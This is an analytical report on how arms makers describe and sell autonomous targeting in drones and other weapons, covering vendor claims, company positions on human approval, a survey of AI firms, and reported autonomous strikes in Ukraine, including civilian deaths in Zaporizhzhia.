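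The company's publicity for its swarm software is hard to reconcile with the product page. In a July 2025 release, STM (2025) described a demonstration in which six Kargus found a mock vehicle and mock personnel. The swarm split up automatically, and three drones with anti-personnel warheads dived towards the personnel while three with armour-piercing warheads dived towards the vehicle. STM wrote that each drone can make its own decisions without a central command unit, and that the system matches drones to categories such as "personnel vs. vehicle". STM did not mention anyone approving the dives.

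Both accounts could be true if an operator approves the swarm's attack as a whole and the software then decides which drone hits which target. One approval would cover several people whom nobody had considered individually. STM should explain this, because its sales text comes closer than any other discussed here to advertising a machine that selects people.

STM's *KARGU* brochure, apparently from 2026, offers a seeker that autonomously detects radio emitters, including the handsets pilots use to control small drones. STM says a human still controls the strike. Homing on radio signals is less reassuring here than with the Harpy, because a person holds the handset and one of the warheads on offer scatters 840 fragments. A weapon that homed on such a signal without human approval would in effect be attacking people.

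### "Fully autonomous capable"

AeroVironment launched the Red Dragon, a one-way attack drone with a range of about 400 kilometres, in May 2025. The customer sets a "target box", an area of any size where the target should be. The drone flies there using its camera and a jam-resistant GPS receiver, though it can also navigate without GPS, and compares the camera's images with a built-in library of targets. When it finds a match, it sends back pictures, and the user has about a minute to approve the attack or have it keep searching. Michael Bigney, the programme director, described all this in TWZ's *Red Dragon Highly-Autonomous One-Way Attack Drone Unveiled*. He listed targets including buildings, compounds and small vehicles, but did not mention people.

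As described, that process has a human trigger, but Bigney also called the design "optional man in the loop". TWZ could not establish whether the drone attacks by itself if it loses its link. Another executive, Jeff Rodrian, said the company builds software around each customer's needs, including the time allowed for a decision, so the approval step appears to be negotiable.

AeroVironment's wording varies. Its press release, *AV Unleashes Red Dragon*, had "Fully Autonomous" in the headline and quoted Rodrian on "autonomous lethality", although it also described the recognition software as an aid to the operator. One version on the company's website, AeroVironment's *AV Unleashes Red Dragon* (2025), drops the phrase from the main headline but has "Fully Autonomous Capable" in the subtitle. Another copy still has the phrase in its opening sentence. These differences could be ordinary editing,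 so they are weak evidence that the company had second thoughts. The word "capable" doesn't help the company much anyway, because the UN expert group's characterisation depends on what a weapon is capable of.

The US Army placed an order for Red Dragon drones worth more than $17 million in March 2026, but DefenseScoop could not determine how much autonomy the Pentagon would allow them (*Army buys Red Dragon long-range attack drones*, 2026). AeroVironment's chief executive had already announced that the drone had been used in combat (Taylor, *One-way attack drone swarm has been used on the battlefield*, 2025), though that does not show that it ever attacked without human approval.

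A Swedish demonstration in 2026 went further, but no armed force seems to have ordered the product. The software firm Scaleout Systems put its recognition program on a cheap loitering munition from BAE Systems Bofors. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked the targets, picked an armoured engineering vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. It did this without communications, while a pilot stood by as a failsafe. The drone relied on a map drawn by a person, according to Amir's (2026) *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. NATO's backing consisted of €100,000 and some support from its start-up programme. In an earlier test, the recognition software ran on a computer board that hobbyists can buy.

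### Drone interceptors still wait for a pilot

The Ukrainian drone interceptors described by DroneXL, drawing on a New York Times report, are less autonomous than the Phalanx, although they also shoot down machines that arrive quickly. SkyFall's P1-SUN spots an attack drone before its pilot can and marks it with a green square. The pilot tells it to follow the target, lets go of the controls and presses a button for the final strike. A rival from MaXon automates 95 percent of an interception, according to Ukraine's defence minister, but only after an operator has selected the target and authorised the attack.

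SkyFall is testing a system that launches interceptors automatically when radar detects an attack. There would still be a human trigger if a pilot had to approve the strike. The company has also tested software that finds people on the ground. In one exercise, the software located a colleague playing a Russian soldier, then waited for the pilot's order. Developers and commanders told reporters that the technology no longer requires a pilot's confirmation, so keeping it is now an ethical choice.

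### Objects and people

The table compares how vendors describe weapons they already sell or supply.

| Weapon | What the machine can pick out | Human approval | People as targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Missiles, aircraft | Not needed in automatic mode | Not advertised, but aircraft can have crews |
| Harpy | Radars | None mentioned | Not advertised |
| Mini Harpy | Radars and targets "of all types" | Optional | Not mentioned or excluded |
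| Red Dragon | Vehicles, buildings | "Optional" | Not mentioned or excluded |
| Kargu | Vehicles, people, radio emitters | Required, according to STM | Anti-personnel warhead on sale |
| P1-SUN | Attack drones | Required | Not advertised for this interceptor |

Vendors sell autonomy more openly against missiles and radars than against people. IAI prints "fully autonomous" on a brochure for a radar-hunting weapon, while STM, which sells an anti-personnel warhead, emphasises the operator's role. Apart from ethics, one reason is probably that missiles and radars have distinctive signatures, whereas it is hard to tell a soldier from a civilian, or an enemy from a friend, with a camera. Technical maturity seems to matter too, because the interceptors' pilots still approve attacks on drones, which have nobody aboard.

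A vendor's refusal would matter most for camera-guided weapons sold for use against "targets" in general, because the customer could otherwise turn a weapon against vehicles into one against people with a software update. A seeker that homes in on radar signals can't select a person who has no transmitter, however the customer uses it. Neither IAI nor AeroVironment promises in its sales material to prevent a camera-guided weapon from being adapted to select people.

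## How do weapons makers answer the demand?

Most weapons makers answer by describing what they sell today. The chief executive of Rheinmetall comes closest to refusing full autonomy, but he was talking about current products and customers. Helsing promises a human role, but the promise is loose enough to allow weapons that fire without human approval. Anduril's founder wants elected governments to set the limits, and he argues that armed forces should use the best technology for lethal decisions even if that means a machine decides. None of these companies seems to have publicly described turning down a request for full autonomy.

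Some weapons makers' statements carry more weight than others. A company that turns down an order gives up money, and one that publishes a rule covering every customer gives outsiders something to hold it to. Even an accurate description of a company's current catalogue does neither, because the company can change the catalogue next year.

### Rheinmetall's "final decision"

Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, builds drones, military vehicles and ships that can steer themselves. Its chief executive, Armin Papperger, spoke to the German news agency dpa in June 2026 at Eurosatory, an arms fair near Paris. According to Kurier's *Rheinmetall-Chef ist für Verbot von KI-Waffeneinsatz*, he said that a human takes the final decision in every system the company makes, and he called this Rheinmetall's "ethical approach".

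Papperger then qualified this, saying that the technology would already allow AI to make the decision, but that neither Rheinmetall nor its NATO customers wanted that. He said it would become difficult if an enemy army left the final decision to AI, so he wanted worldwide rules with clear limits, as there are for nuclear weapons. StratPost's *Rheinmetall CEO Urges Human Control of AI Weapons*, its English version of the interview, reports him saying that an ethics council or a UN resolution would have to set these rules, because a company or an individual could not. According to Kurier's headline, he favours a ban on the use of AI weapons, but none of his quoted remarks go that far.

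Papperger stated the commitment in the present tense. He did not promise that Rheinmetall would refuse if a NATO army changed its mind, and his remark about enemies suggests that he expects some armies might. Nor did he say that Rheinmetall had refused any request. If his customers don't want full autonomy, they have presumably not asked him for it, so the interview is better evidence about demand than about whether Rheinmetall would turn down a sale. Even on demand he overgeneralised, since the British minister Al Carns had asked a few weeks earlier for the option of taking the human out of the loop.

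It is also unclear what Papperger counts as the final decision. Rheinmetall makes guns for air defence, where automatic firing has the longest history. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 directive, says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. If switching a gun to automatic counts as the final decision, nearly every weapon on the market meets Papperger's standard. If he meant that a person approves each target, the commitment is strong, and Rheinmetall should confirm that it applies to the guns.

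His call for global rules makes commercial sense, because a company that refuses alone loses the sale to a competitor, while a rule that binds every company costs it much less. But governments have just given the UN expert group two more years, so the rule he wants will not come soon.

### How much "on the loop" permits

Helsing, a Munich company founded in 2021, makes military AI software and a strike drone, the HX-2. It states on the drone's product page, *HX-2*, that a human "needs to be in or on the loop for all critical decisions". It also advertises there that the drone can search for, re-identify and engage targets without a signal or a continuous data connection.

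A human "on the loop" may have little control over an attack. Suppose one operator watches ten drones, and all ten find a vehicle in the same minute. An operator in the loop has to approve each target, so some of the drones wait. If the operator is only on the loop, the drones attack unless stopped, which leaves six seconds to stop each attack, and no chance if jamming cuts the link. A company could sell this second system and still say that a human was "in or on the loop" when the attack began.

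Helsing's product page does not make clear whether a person always picks the target. "Re-identify" suggests that a person picked it before the link dropped and the drone only has to find it again, which is little more than terminal guidance. But the page lists "search for" as a separate ability. It also does not define "critical decisions", so a customer could argue that the critical decision was to launch. The principle would then cover both of the hypothetical drones described earlier, the one that steers to a vehicle its operator has marked and the one that hunts over an area for 20 minutes.

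Helsing's spokespeople have used stronger language than its written principle. Barone (2026) reports in *Helsing's HX 2 simulator at Enforce Tac* that, at the Nuremberg security fair, they stressed human-in-the-loop control and said operators keep the authority to engage. The training simulator on show offered several autonomy modes, from highly assisted to more manual control. Barone's account does not make clear whether every mode requires approval before a strike. The written principle is the safer guide to what Helsing would be willing to sell, because it is looser and the company chose to publish it.

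Helsing also has an internal ethics process. It says all staff can contribute to and "critically challenge" its ethical decisions, including those on technology, deployment and which countries may buy. Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, describes company-wide ethics workshops but adds that the co-founders make the final decision on customer countries. Helsing first used the Economist's Democracy Index to judge countries, but found that it missed grey areas, such as the moral standards a country holds itself to in a conflict.

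Helsing's process seems better developed for choosing buyers than for limiting weapons. Staff can give their views, but nothing public shows that they can block a feature. A published example of Helsing dropping a mode after staff objected would be good evidence that they can, but there does not seem to be one.

Helsing does anticipate pressure, writing that enforcing its principle takes conviction, "especially in the face of adversaries taking shortcuts". Papperger sees an unscrupulous enemy as making his position difficult, while Helsing sees one as a reason to stand firm. Helsing's principle is also easier to keep because it already allows a human veto in place of approval.

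### BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin

BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms company, set out a design philosophy in *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (10 September 2026). Its technology director, Robert Merryweather, imagines a team of drones that finds a target, works out a route and chooses a drone for the strike, then stops so that a person can make the next decision.

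In Merryweather's design, a separate governance layer is responsible for stopping the drones. Other parts of the software react to danger, make tactical choices and replan the mission. Before the drones act on any proposal, the governance layer checks it against fixed constraints, including the rules of engagement, geographical boundaries and human authorisation. The layer is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same answer, and it makes no recommendations of its own. This arrangement is sensible because a mistake by the mission-planning AI cannot by itself authorise an attack.

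The layer's effect depends on what the customer enters as authorisation. If an officer's order to attack every launcher in an area counts, as it could in the Pentagon's swarm contest, the layer would correctly check that order, but there would still be no human pulling the trigger. Merryweather wants systems that "always leave the right decisions in human hands", but he doesn't list those decisions. His drones are also hypothetical, unlike the munition from BAE's Bofors subsidiary that picked its target in the Swedish demonstration.

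Lockheed Martin, the largest American arms company, puts more emphasis on speed. In a press release of 26 August 2026, it advertised battle-management software for missile defence with "AI driven, algorithmic shot selection" that draws on thousands of simulations (Lockheed Martin, 2026). It said this gives operators "machine speed decision making" and can save expensive interceptors.

Shot selection means matching interceptors to incoming missiles. Suppose 20 missiles are approaching and a battery has 12 expensive interceptors and 30 cheap ones. The software can compare a huge number of pairings and propose one plan far faster than an officer could. The officer may still have to approve the plan, which would keep a human trigger of a kind, but nobody can check 20 pairings at machine speed. Lockheed's wording includes the operator but leaves unclear how much of the decision the operator makes.

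Lockheed Martin's *Autonomous Technology in Uncrewed Systems* describes automating routine or hazardous flight tasks so that people can "concentrate on strategic decisions". The passage is about pilots and first responders, so it is not a policy on weapons. Even if Lockheed applied the phrase to weapons, it would not guarantee that a person approves each strike, because soldiers would normally call that a tactical decision. The page also lists a test, announced on 20 August, in which Lockheed and the boat maker Saildrone fired two missiles from an uncrewed vessel. The fire-control equipment is called a "remote engagement system", which suggests that a person fired the missiles from a distance.

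A company's promise about weapons can leave out command software, which CSIS argues may make the decision to strike. That argument applies to Lockheed's battle manager, Palantir's Maven Smart System and Helsing's Altra platform, which coordinates drones and artillery.

### Anduril and the case for building it

Palmer Luckey, who founded the American weapons company Anduril in 2017, has made the most open case for letting machines decide. In an April 2025 TED talk, he argued that there would be no moral high ground in falling behind on autonomous systems (Defence Connect, *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey*). He told Fox News that December that life-and-death decisions are so morally fraught that they should be made with the best technology available, whatever it is (Thubron, *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives*). In a longer version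 of the quotation, in Briefly's *Anduril's Palmer Luckey makes an ethical case for using AI in war*, he rejects inferior technology even if it lets people say that they never let a robot decide who lives and who dies.

Luckey's argument depends on the machine being better at the task. He defended that claim in a Hoover Institution (2026) interview recorded on 7 May. He said critics have large language models in mind, which hallucinate, but the AI that flies a fighter jet is radically different. Engineers can build software that responds exactly the same way every time and can formally verify it, meaning they prove mathematically that it meets its specification. He said he would bet his life that a system comparing heat, outline, radio emissions and wake would never mistake a fishing boat for a Chinese destroyer.

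Luckey is probably right about the destroyer, which is huge and unlike anything else at sea, but that example doesn't show that a weapon could handle harder cases. A deterministic program can give the same wrong answer every time. Formal verification could prove that a drone never fires outside its boundary, but nobody has a specification for telling which of two men in a field is a soldier. Semafor's *Autonomous weapons need more guardrails as AI takes hold* contrasts a weapon with a 90 percent chance of hitting the intended target with one that has a 99.9999 percent chance. Over 1,000 strikes, the first would fail about 100 times and the second would most likely never fail. Luckey gave Hoover no comparable error rates for Anduril's products.

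Even if a detector is excellent, a person can still look at its output before approving a strike, so its accuracy alone doesn't justify removing the person. Removing the person helps only if human approval causes more harm, through delay and bad judgment, than it prevents. Luckey would need evidence of that for anything slower than missile defence.

Luckey leaves it to the state to set the limits. *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) reports what he told the New York Post in March 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. He said that a defence company which goes beyond the law in choosing its customers is asking for a "corporatocracy". Two months later, he told his Hoover interviewer "Don't trust me", pointing out that he makes billions of dollars from arms. He advised anyone frightened of AI weapons to ask the military officers who write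 the doctrine for them.

Anduril has more influence than this suggests. Luckey calls it a product company, meaning that it chooses which weapons to build, develops them with its own money, and then sells them to the government. It put $900 million into the Fury, an uncrewed fighter jet, and the factory for it. Such a company makes many design choices before the customer writes a requirement, so it can't attribute all of them to the customer. Luckey also said Anduril has two showrooms, one for its public products and one that only governments may enter. Public statements by arms companies, including his, may therefore leave out the products that matter most to this question.

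Anduril's software, as outsiders have described it, has tighter limits on autonomy than the arguments of the company's founder, Luckey, would require. Lattice lets one operator direct a team of uncrewed systems, including the Fury. According to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I*, its AI only proposes actions and does not independently authorise or execute lethal force. The institute calls this "human-on-the-loop", although a system that needs a person's authorisation is better described as "human-in-the-loop". This requirement is a feature of a current product, and given what Luckey has argued, Anduril would have no principled reason to keep it if the Pentagon wanted something else.

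### Shield AI and Foundation

Shield AI, another American company, sells an AI pilot called Hivemind that has flown on more than 30 types of platform, including the Fury and Ukrainian one-way attack drones. In *Betting on Autonomous Aircraft*, a 2026 War on the Rocks interview, its co-founder Brandon Tseng, a former Navy SEAL, calls for more emphasis on autonomy. He argues that more accurate targeting makes a kill more likely and leaves more weapons for other targets. He says Ukraine forced the company to design for "zero dependency on connectivity as a hard requirement".

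That requirement limits when a human can make the decision, because nobody can approve a target that the aircraft finds after its link drops. It is unclear from Tseng's remarks whether Hivemind would attack such a target. A drone maker that lacks autonomy can also buy it quickly, because about 90 percent of the software carries over from one machine to the next, and two engineers can now get an AI pilot flying on a one-way attack drone in under two weeks.

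Some newer founders want autonomous weapons. Sankaet Pathak's San Francisco company, Foundation, makes humanoid robots and in May 2026 released footage of one loading a mortar. Duncan (2026) reports in the Washington Post article *Killer robots are on the horizon* that Pathak can envision autonomous weapons with robots making quick decisions on the battlefield. Duncan places him in an increasingly vocal group of Silicon Valley founders and investors, and contrasts him with leading robot companies that have promised not to arm their machines. Their promise is firmer than any made by the weapons makers covered here, but they were not selling weapons to begin with.

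| Company | Speaker and date | Position | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rheinmetall | Armin Papperger, June 2026 | Makes no system without a human final decision, and NATO customers don't want one | Present products, presented as company ethics |
| Helsing | Company website | A human "in or on the loop" for critical decisions | General principle |
| BAE Systems | Robert Merryweather, September 2026 | Software should stop at the limit of its authority | Design philosophy |
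| Lockheed Martin | Press release, August 2026 | Software selects shots at machine speed for operators | Product description |
| Anduril | Palmer Luckey, April 2025 to May 2026 | Use the best technology and let government set limits | Argument for building it |
| Shield AI | Brandon Tseng, 2026 | More autonomy, with no reliance on a link | Design requirement |
| Foundation | Sankaet Pathak, August 2026 | Envisions robots making quick battlefield decisions | Argument for building it |

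No company in the table rules out full autonomy permanently. Rheinmetall is best described as unwilling to build it as long as its customers don't want it. Helsing's wording leaves room for the customer to choose, as do the optional modes AeroVironment and IAI advertise. A few Ukrainian firms still require a pilot's approval, even though their technology no longer needs it and they face much stronger demand.

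### What AI executives told a Pentagon lawyer

Executives may speak more freely when nobody will publish their names. In the doctoral thesis *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) studied how American AI companies decide whether to work with the Defense Department. Most of the companies were not weapons makers but sold products such as data analysis, computer vision, language processing and cybersecurity, so the results apply more to suppliers of software and components.

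Bowne, a lawyer employed by the department, invited 370 companies to take a survey, and 111 completed it. He then interviewed 15 people, chosen from 58 volunteers to give a range of company sizes, locations and experience. Eleven were top executives, including seven chief executives. Three of the 15 companies had no business with the department, and one had the department as its only customer.

About 65 percent of survey respondents agreed at least somewhat that their company is comfortable that the Pentagon may use its product "for lethal purposes", while 11 percent disagreed and the rest were neutral. In the interviews, nobody called the ethics of military use an absolute "deal breaker", but several people from start-ups said their companies would not be comfortable supplying technology for lethal use even with a human in control. Such companies could still sell the Pentagon products for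 other uses, such as translation software. Most interviewees would accept a contract that could have lethal results, and several thought that human control made the more harmful uses easier to accept.

An interviewee from a large company said it would probably build cars for the military but might not build tanks. It would also supply rugged computers for machine learning, and whether to put one on a drone with a vision model would be the customer's decision ("that's up to you"). Such a limit restricts only what the company builds, so it would not stop anyone from using the computer in a fully autonomous weapon.

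The study can't show how common any of these views are. Even if Bowne had picked 15 companies at random and found none that refused military work on ethical grounds, the true share of refusers could plausibly have been as high as 18 percent. He picked from volunteers, and companies hostile to the Pentagon were probably less likely to volunteer. He told participants who employed him and acknowledges that this almost certainly had some effect. The interviews also seem to predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine by at least a year, since Bowne described the interviewees in an article of February 2021.

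Bowne's survey is also limited because "lethal purposes" covers both a missile that a pilot fires and a drone that picks its own target. Bowne cites a separate survey by Ryseff and colleagues, who found technologists much more comfortable with military AI under soldiers' supervision than with fully autonomous systems. Companies that accept lethal use may therefore still object to full autonomy.

### Why firms say they hold back

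Papperger's most concrete reason is the customer's wishes, and Luckey would let the government's instructions decide, so both positions change when the customer's wishes do. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warns that a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI apparently removed a requirement about human judgment for operators of autonomous weapons. The removal is uncertain because Directive 3000.09, which contains such a requirement, seems to have stayed in force.

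Several of Bowne's interviewees took comfort from the armed forces' duty to obey the law of armed conflict, which restricts whom and what they may attack, but that law does not expressly require a person to approve each target. New American legislation may not require this either. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that emphasises human judgment but largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them and of military AI, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

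For now, doubt about reliability is a good reason to have a human decide when to fire, but that reason weakens as the software improves. Semafor describes the step from today's weapons to AI that finds its own targets as mainly a software challenge. Helsing already advertises over-the-air updates for the HX-2, so the drone's abilities can change after delivery. A company that objects to autonomous weapons only because they are unreliable is likely to sell them once they test well.

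**Reputation** matters most to companies with civilian customers. One of Bowne's interviewees worried that a company whose AI contributed to killing, even indirectly through surveillance, would lose access to the commercial market. Others admitted that they based decisions about defence work on how they expected that market to react. Rheinmetall and Anduril sell mainly to governments, so they have much less civilian business to lose.

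**Staff** can restrain a company if enough of them object. Thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon drone project in 2018, and the company withdrew. Weapons companies recruit different people. Torsten Reil, a co-founder of Helsing, has said that he could not understand the Google protest and wondered who would do such work if the best engineers there would not. Luckey estimates that 15 to 20 percent of Anduril's roughly 7,000 employees are military veterans. Some employees at the two companies may well object to a weapon that chooses its own targets, but few people join either company with doubts about building weapons at all.

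## What has happened in Ukraine, where the demand is strongest?

Ukrainian drone companies have better reasons than almost anyone to sell full autonomy, yet the best-documented ones leave the choice of target to a pilot. There seems to be no public case of a Ukrainian company turning down an order for full autonomy. The state's rules and the limits of the technology explain more of the restraint than company refusals do. Even so, both the Ukrainian and Russian armies have reportedly used drones that picked their own targets. The evidence that Ukraine has done so is mostly one drone maker's account of a test in 2024. The evidence for Russia is the wreckage of drones that attacked the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and killed three civilians.

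### Jamming and a shortage of soldiers

A pilot steers a small attack drone by radio, watching the video it sends back. The radio link tends to fail near the end of the attack. As the drone drops towards a vehicle, hills and buildings start to block the signal, and the drone gets closer to any jammer protecting the vehicle. The pilot can find the target and then lose the picture with a few hundred metres to go.

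Both armies want drones that can cope with jamming. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described both sides racing to automate targeting and coordination between drones. Savanevskyi, a Ukrainian specialist in drone autonomy, told the news site LB.ua that a jammer is useless against a drone that navigates and decides for itself, so the defender has to shoot the drone down.

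Ukraine also has fewer soldiers than Russia. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the Defence AI Centre A1, which the defence ministry opened in March 2026, calls AI "our asymmetric response to the enemy's numerical superiority" in LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026). Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister until summer 2026, wants machines to do the fighting whenever possible, according to NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*.

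Brigadier General Lebedenko, the deputy commander-in-chief, wants algorithms to analyse incoming information and assign tasks to weapons. In Ukrinform's *Deputy commander-in-chief of AFU*, he says that current systems remove up to half of the false targets in sensor data. This is useful, but people still have a lot to check. If 40 of 100 alerts were false and the software removed 20 of the false ones, a quarter of the remaining 80 would still be false.

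These officials want software to do much more of the work, but none of them is asking a company to remove human control over firing. Kateryna Bondar's earlier CSIS study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, also found that Ukraine wanted fewer soldiers directly involved in fighting, but that human oversight remained critical in decisions to attack.

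### The last 500 metres

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company run by Yaroslav Azhnyuk, sells a guidance module that takes over from the pilot when the link to the drone is most likely to fail. Its drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, combines a cheap airframe with a camera and a small computer that flies it for about the last 500 metres to the target. Dozens of Ukrainian units use the drone, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*.

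NPR's reporters watched a test in a field outside Kyiv. A pilot flew the drone by hand and selected an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. When a red flash showed that the drone had locked on, he let go of the controls. The drone then flew itself to the car while its software constantly corrected the course. The company trained that software on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. The head of the test team told NPR that humans select the target. This drone is a real version of the hypothetical drone A, which attacks one vehicle that its operator has seen and marked.

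One brigade's hit rate reportedly rose from 20 to 80 percent with the module, which would cut the average number of drones used per hit from five to 1.25. But no published trial seems to support these figures, and a comparison within one brigade can mislead. The pilots may have improved in the meantime, for example, or used the module mostly on easier targets.

A government test gives better evidence that this kind of guidance works. Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the state's defence technology cluster, invited seven companies to attack a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, acquire the vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company passed if it hit the vehicle in two of three attempts. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase, according to its report *Ministry of Defence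 and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*.

Three attempts are too few to establish one company's hit rate. A drone that hits half the time would pass half the time, and one that hits 80 percent of the time would pass about 90 percent of the time. But if all seven products had hit only half the time, the chance of six or more passing would have been about 6 percent. So the typical hit rate in the test was probably well above half. The ministry doesn't mention jamming the drones during the test, so their results at the front could be worse.

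The test is also unusually clear evidence of what a wartime customer asks for. The ministry required drones to finish an attack alone, while stating that a human still decides whether to strike. It reported that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, and that Ukrainian units use more than 70 AI systems to strike targets. A company can sell to this large market for autonomy without offering full autonomy.

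The Bumblebee, an attack drone from American companies led by Eric Schmidt, reportedly also flies the last part of an attack by itself after a pilot has picked the target. Savanevskyi told LB.ua that Schmidt's weapons are in active use at the front, which he considers unusual for a Western manufacturer. He said most of the others have brought a weapon to Ukraine once or twice to test it, while Ukrainian companies can draw on thousands of combat uses.

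Azhnyuk has not ruled out going beyond terminal guidance. He told NPR that his drones are "just sort of calculators" and very far from a Terminator, but that drones may designate their own targets some years from now. He argued that Ukraine will lose if Russia uses AI to make decisions in attack and Ukraine refuses to use it in defence, and that if Ukraine loses, it won't be able to argue about the ethics of AI at all. Machines decide in microseconds, he said, while human control takes minutes, hours and sometimes days.

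Azhnyuk's argument is strong for defence against a large drone attack, but weaker for the product his company demonstrated. The pilot in the field needed only moments to choose the car, and software can shorten the longer delays elsewhere without choosing whom to attack. The argument also gives a company no reason to refuse full autonomy once an enemy has it, and Ukrainian officials now believe Russia does.

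### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

At a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in June 2026, Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a test about two years earlier. The test took place near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, during what the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal says was a Ukrainian counter-attack. Ten quadcopters in "Terminator" mode flew to a set area, searched it with AI and attacked what they found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that "everything it sees will be killed" and that there was no connection to the drones and no video.

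Nobody watched the attack through the drones' cameras. The Ukrainians later inspected the area with piloted drones, and Kokhanovskyy summarised the findings as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The ten drones were plausibly responsible, but artillery or other drones could also have killed people there during a counter-attack. The inspection also could not show how the software chose its targets, or whether either soldier was already wounded or trying to surrender. According to 24 Kanal, nobody has published footage or other proof.

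If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the ten drones made only two or three hits, on two soldiers and a truck. Ordinary drones would do about as well at the 20 percent hit rate reported for that one brigade. This doesn't prove that the software performed badly, because there may have been few targets in the area. But one academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown that keeping humans in the loop is militarily more effective.

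Accounts differ on whose drones they were. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* attributes them to Kokhanovskyy's company and says the company has not repeated the trial. Tom's Hardware calls him a drone maker and technology supplier but does not say he built these drones, and his "we just launch it" could refer to his company or to Ukrainians generally. If his company did build them, it supplied fully autonomous weapons to an army at war. For now, it is safer to treat him as a source on the test than as the supplier of the drones.

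Gerald Mako writes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to. He adds that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether an attack was legal. Fedorov may have come closer to confirming the test. A later article, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, reports his remarks to the New York Times about autonomous weapons and mentions the 2024 killings in the same sentence, but it does not make clear whether he spoke about the killings himself.

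### A rule without a published text

Press accounts of the test agree that Ukraine now has a rule against this kind of attack. Mako describes it as a ban on using AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that the defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require humans to verify targets in that final stage. It also states that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on deploying autonomous weapons. Both statements could be true if the rule is an internal instruction, but the article doesn't identify any document.

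No law seems to contain the rule. Manko, Klishin and Bilenkova (2025), three Ukrainian academics who reviewed the legal rules on AI in military command, found no publicly known law that directly governs AI in military systems. They recommended writing the principle of human control into orders and instructions. Ukraine's 2025 submission to the United Nations on military AI lists fully autonomous weapons among the main risks to peace but does not mention a national ban.

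The closest public text is a booklet of guidelines, Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026). Two of its four authors are lawyers in the command of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the branch that specialises in drones. The booklet states that decisions to attack with an autonomous system must remain under "meaningful human control", both when selecting the target and at the moment of attack. A more specific checklist for crews leaves the final decision to the operator. If an autonomous system loses its link, it should return to base, shut down or neutralise itself.

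That last provision would remove the main military advantage of full autonomy, but it would not affect The Fourth Law's drone as NPR described it. The booklet defines an autonomous system much as the Pentagon does, and in NPR's account the pilot selects the target. The drone could still strike if it lost its link after the pilot had locked it onto a target.

However, the booklet is a recommendation to operators and commanders "for study and application", not an order, and it acknowledges that Ukraine's armed forces lack clear regulations on such systems. Under its checklist, a crew may not launch until it has confirmed every point "or a superior commander's authorisation is obtained". Read literally, this allows a senior officer to approve a launch even if the operator will not have the final decision.

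The ban on AI in the final stage is therefore probably an internal order, or a condition the ministry sets when it approves and buys weapons. It can still be effective, since a company that wants to sell to the Ukrainian army has to satisfy the ministry. But the ministry could change it quickly without a vote in parliament.

The state has already allowed exceptions. Fedorov told the New York Times that in recent months Ukraine had tested its own fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), nobody has reported deaths from those attacks. The rule may exempt tests or attacks on objects, or the ministry may have set it aside. Either way, a Ukrainian company could supply fully autonomous systems for some purposes with the state's approval.

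### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian Molniya drones, a cheap, mass-produced fixed-wing model, attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. One hit the wall of a nearby apartment building and exploded close to people sheltering below. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

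Ukrainian investigators concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, and the New York Times published their findings in August. They had found cameras in the wreckage but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting. The drones also carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers. Because the Russians hadn't encrypted the data, investigators could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code listing the kinds of objects the drones would attack.

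The investigators believe that an operator sent each drone to the petrol station and that software then chose something there to hit, such as a propane tank. Bondar told the New York Times that this was the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians.

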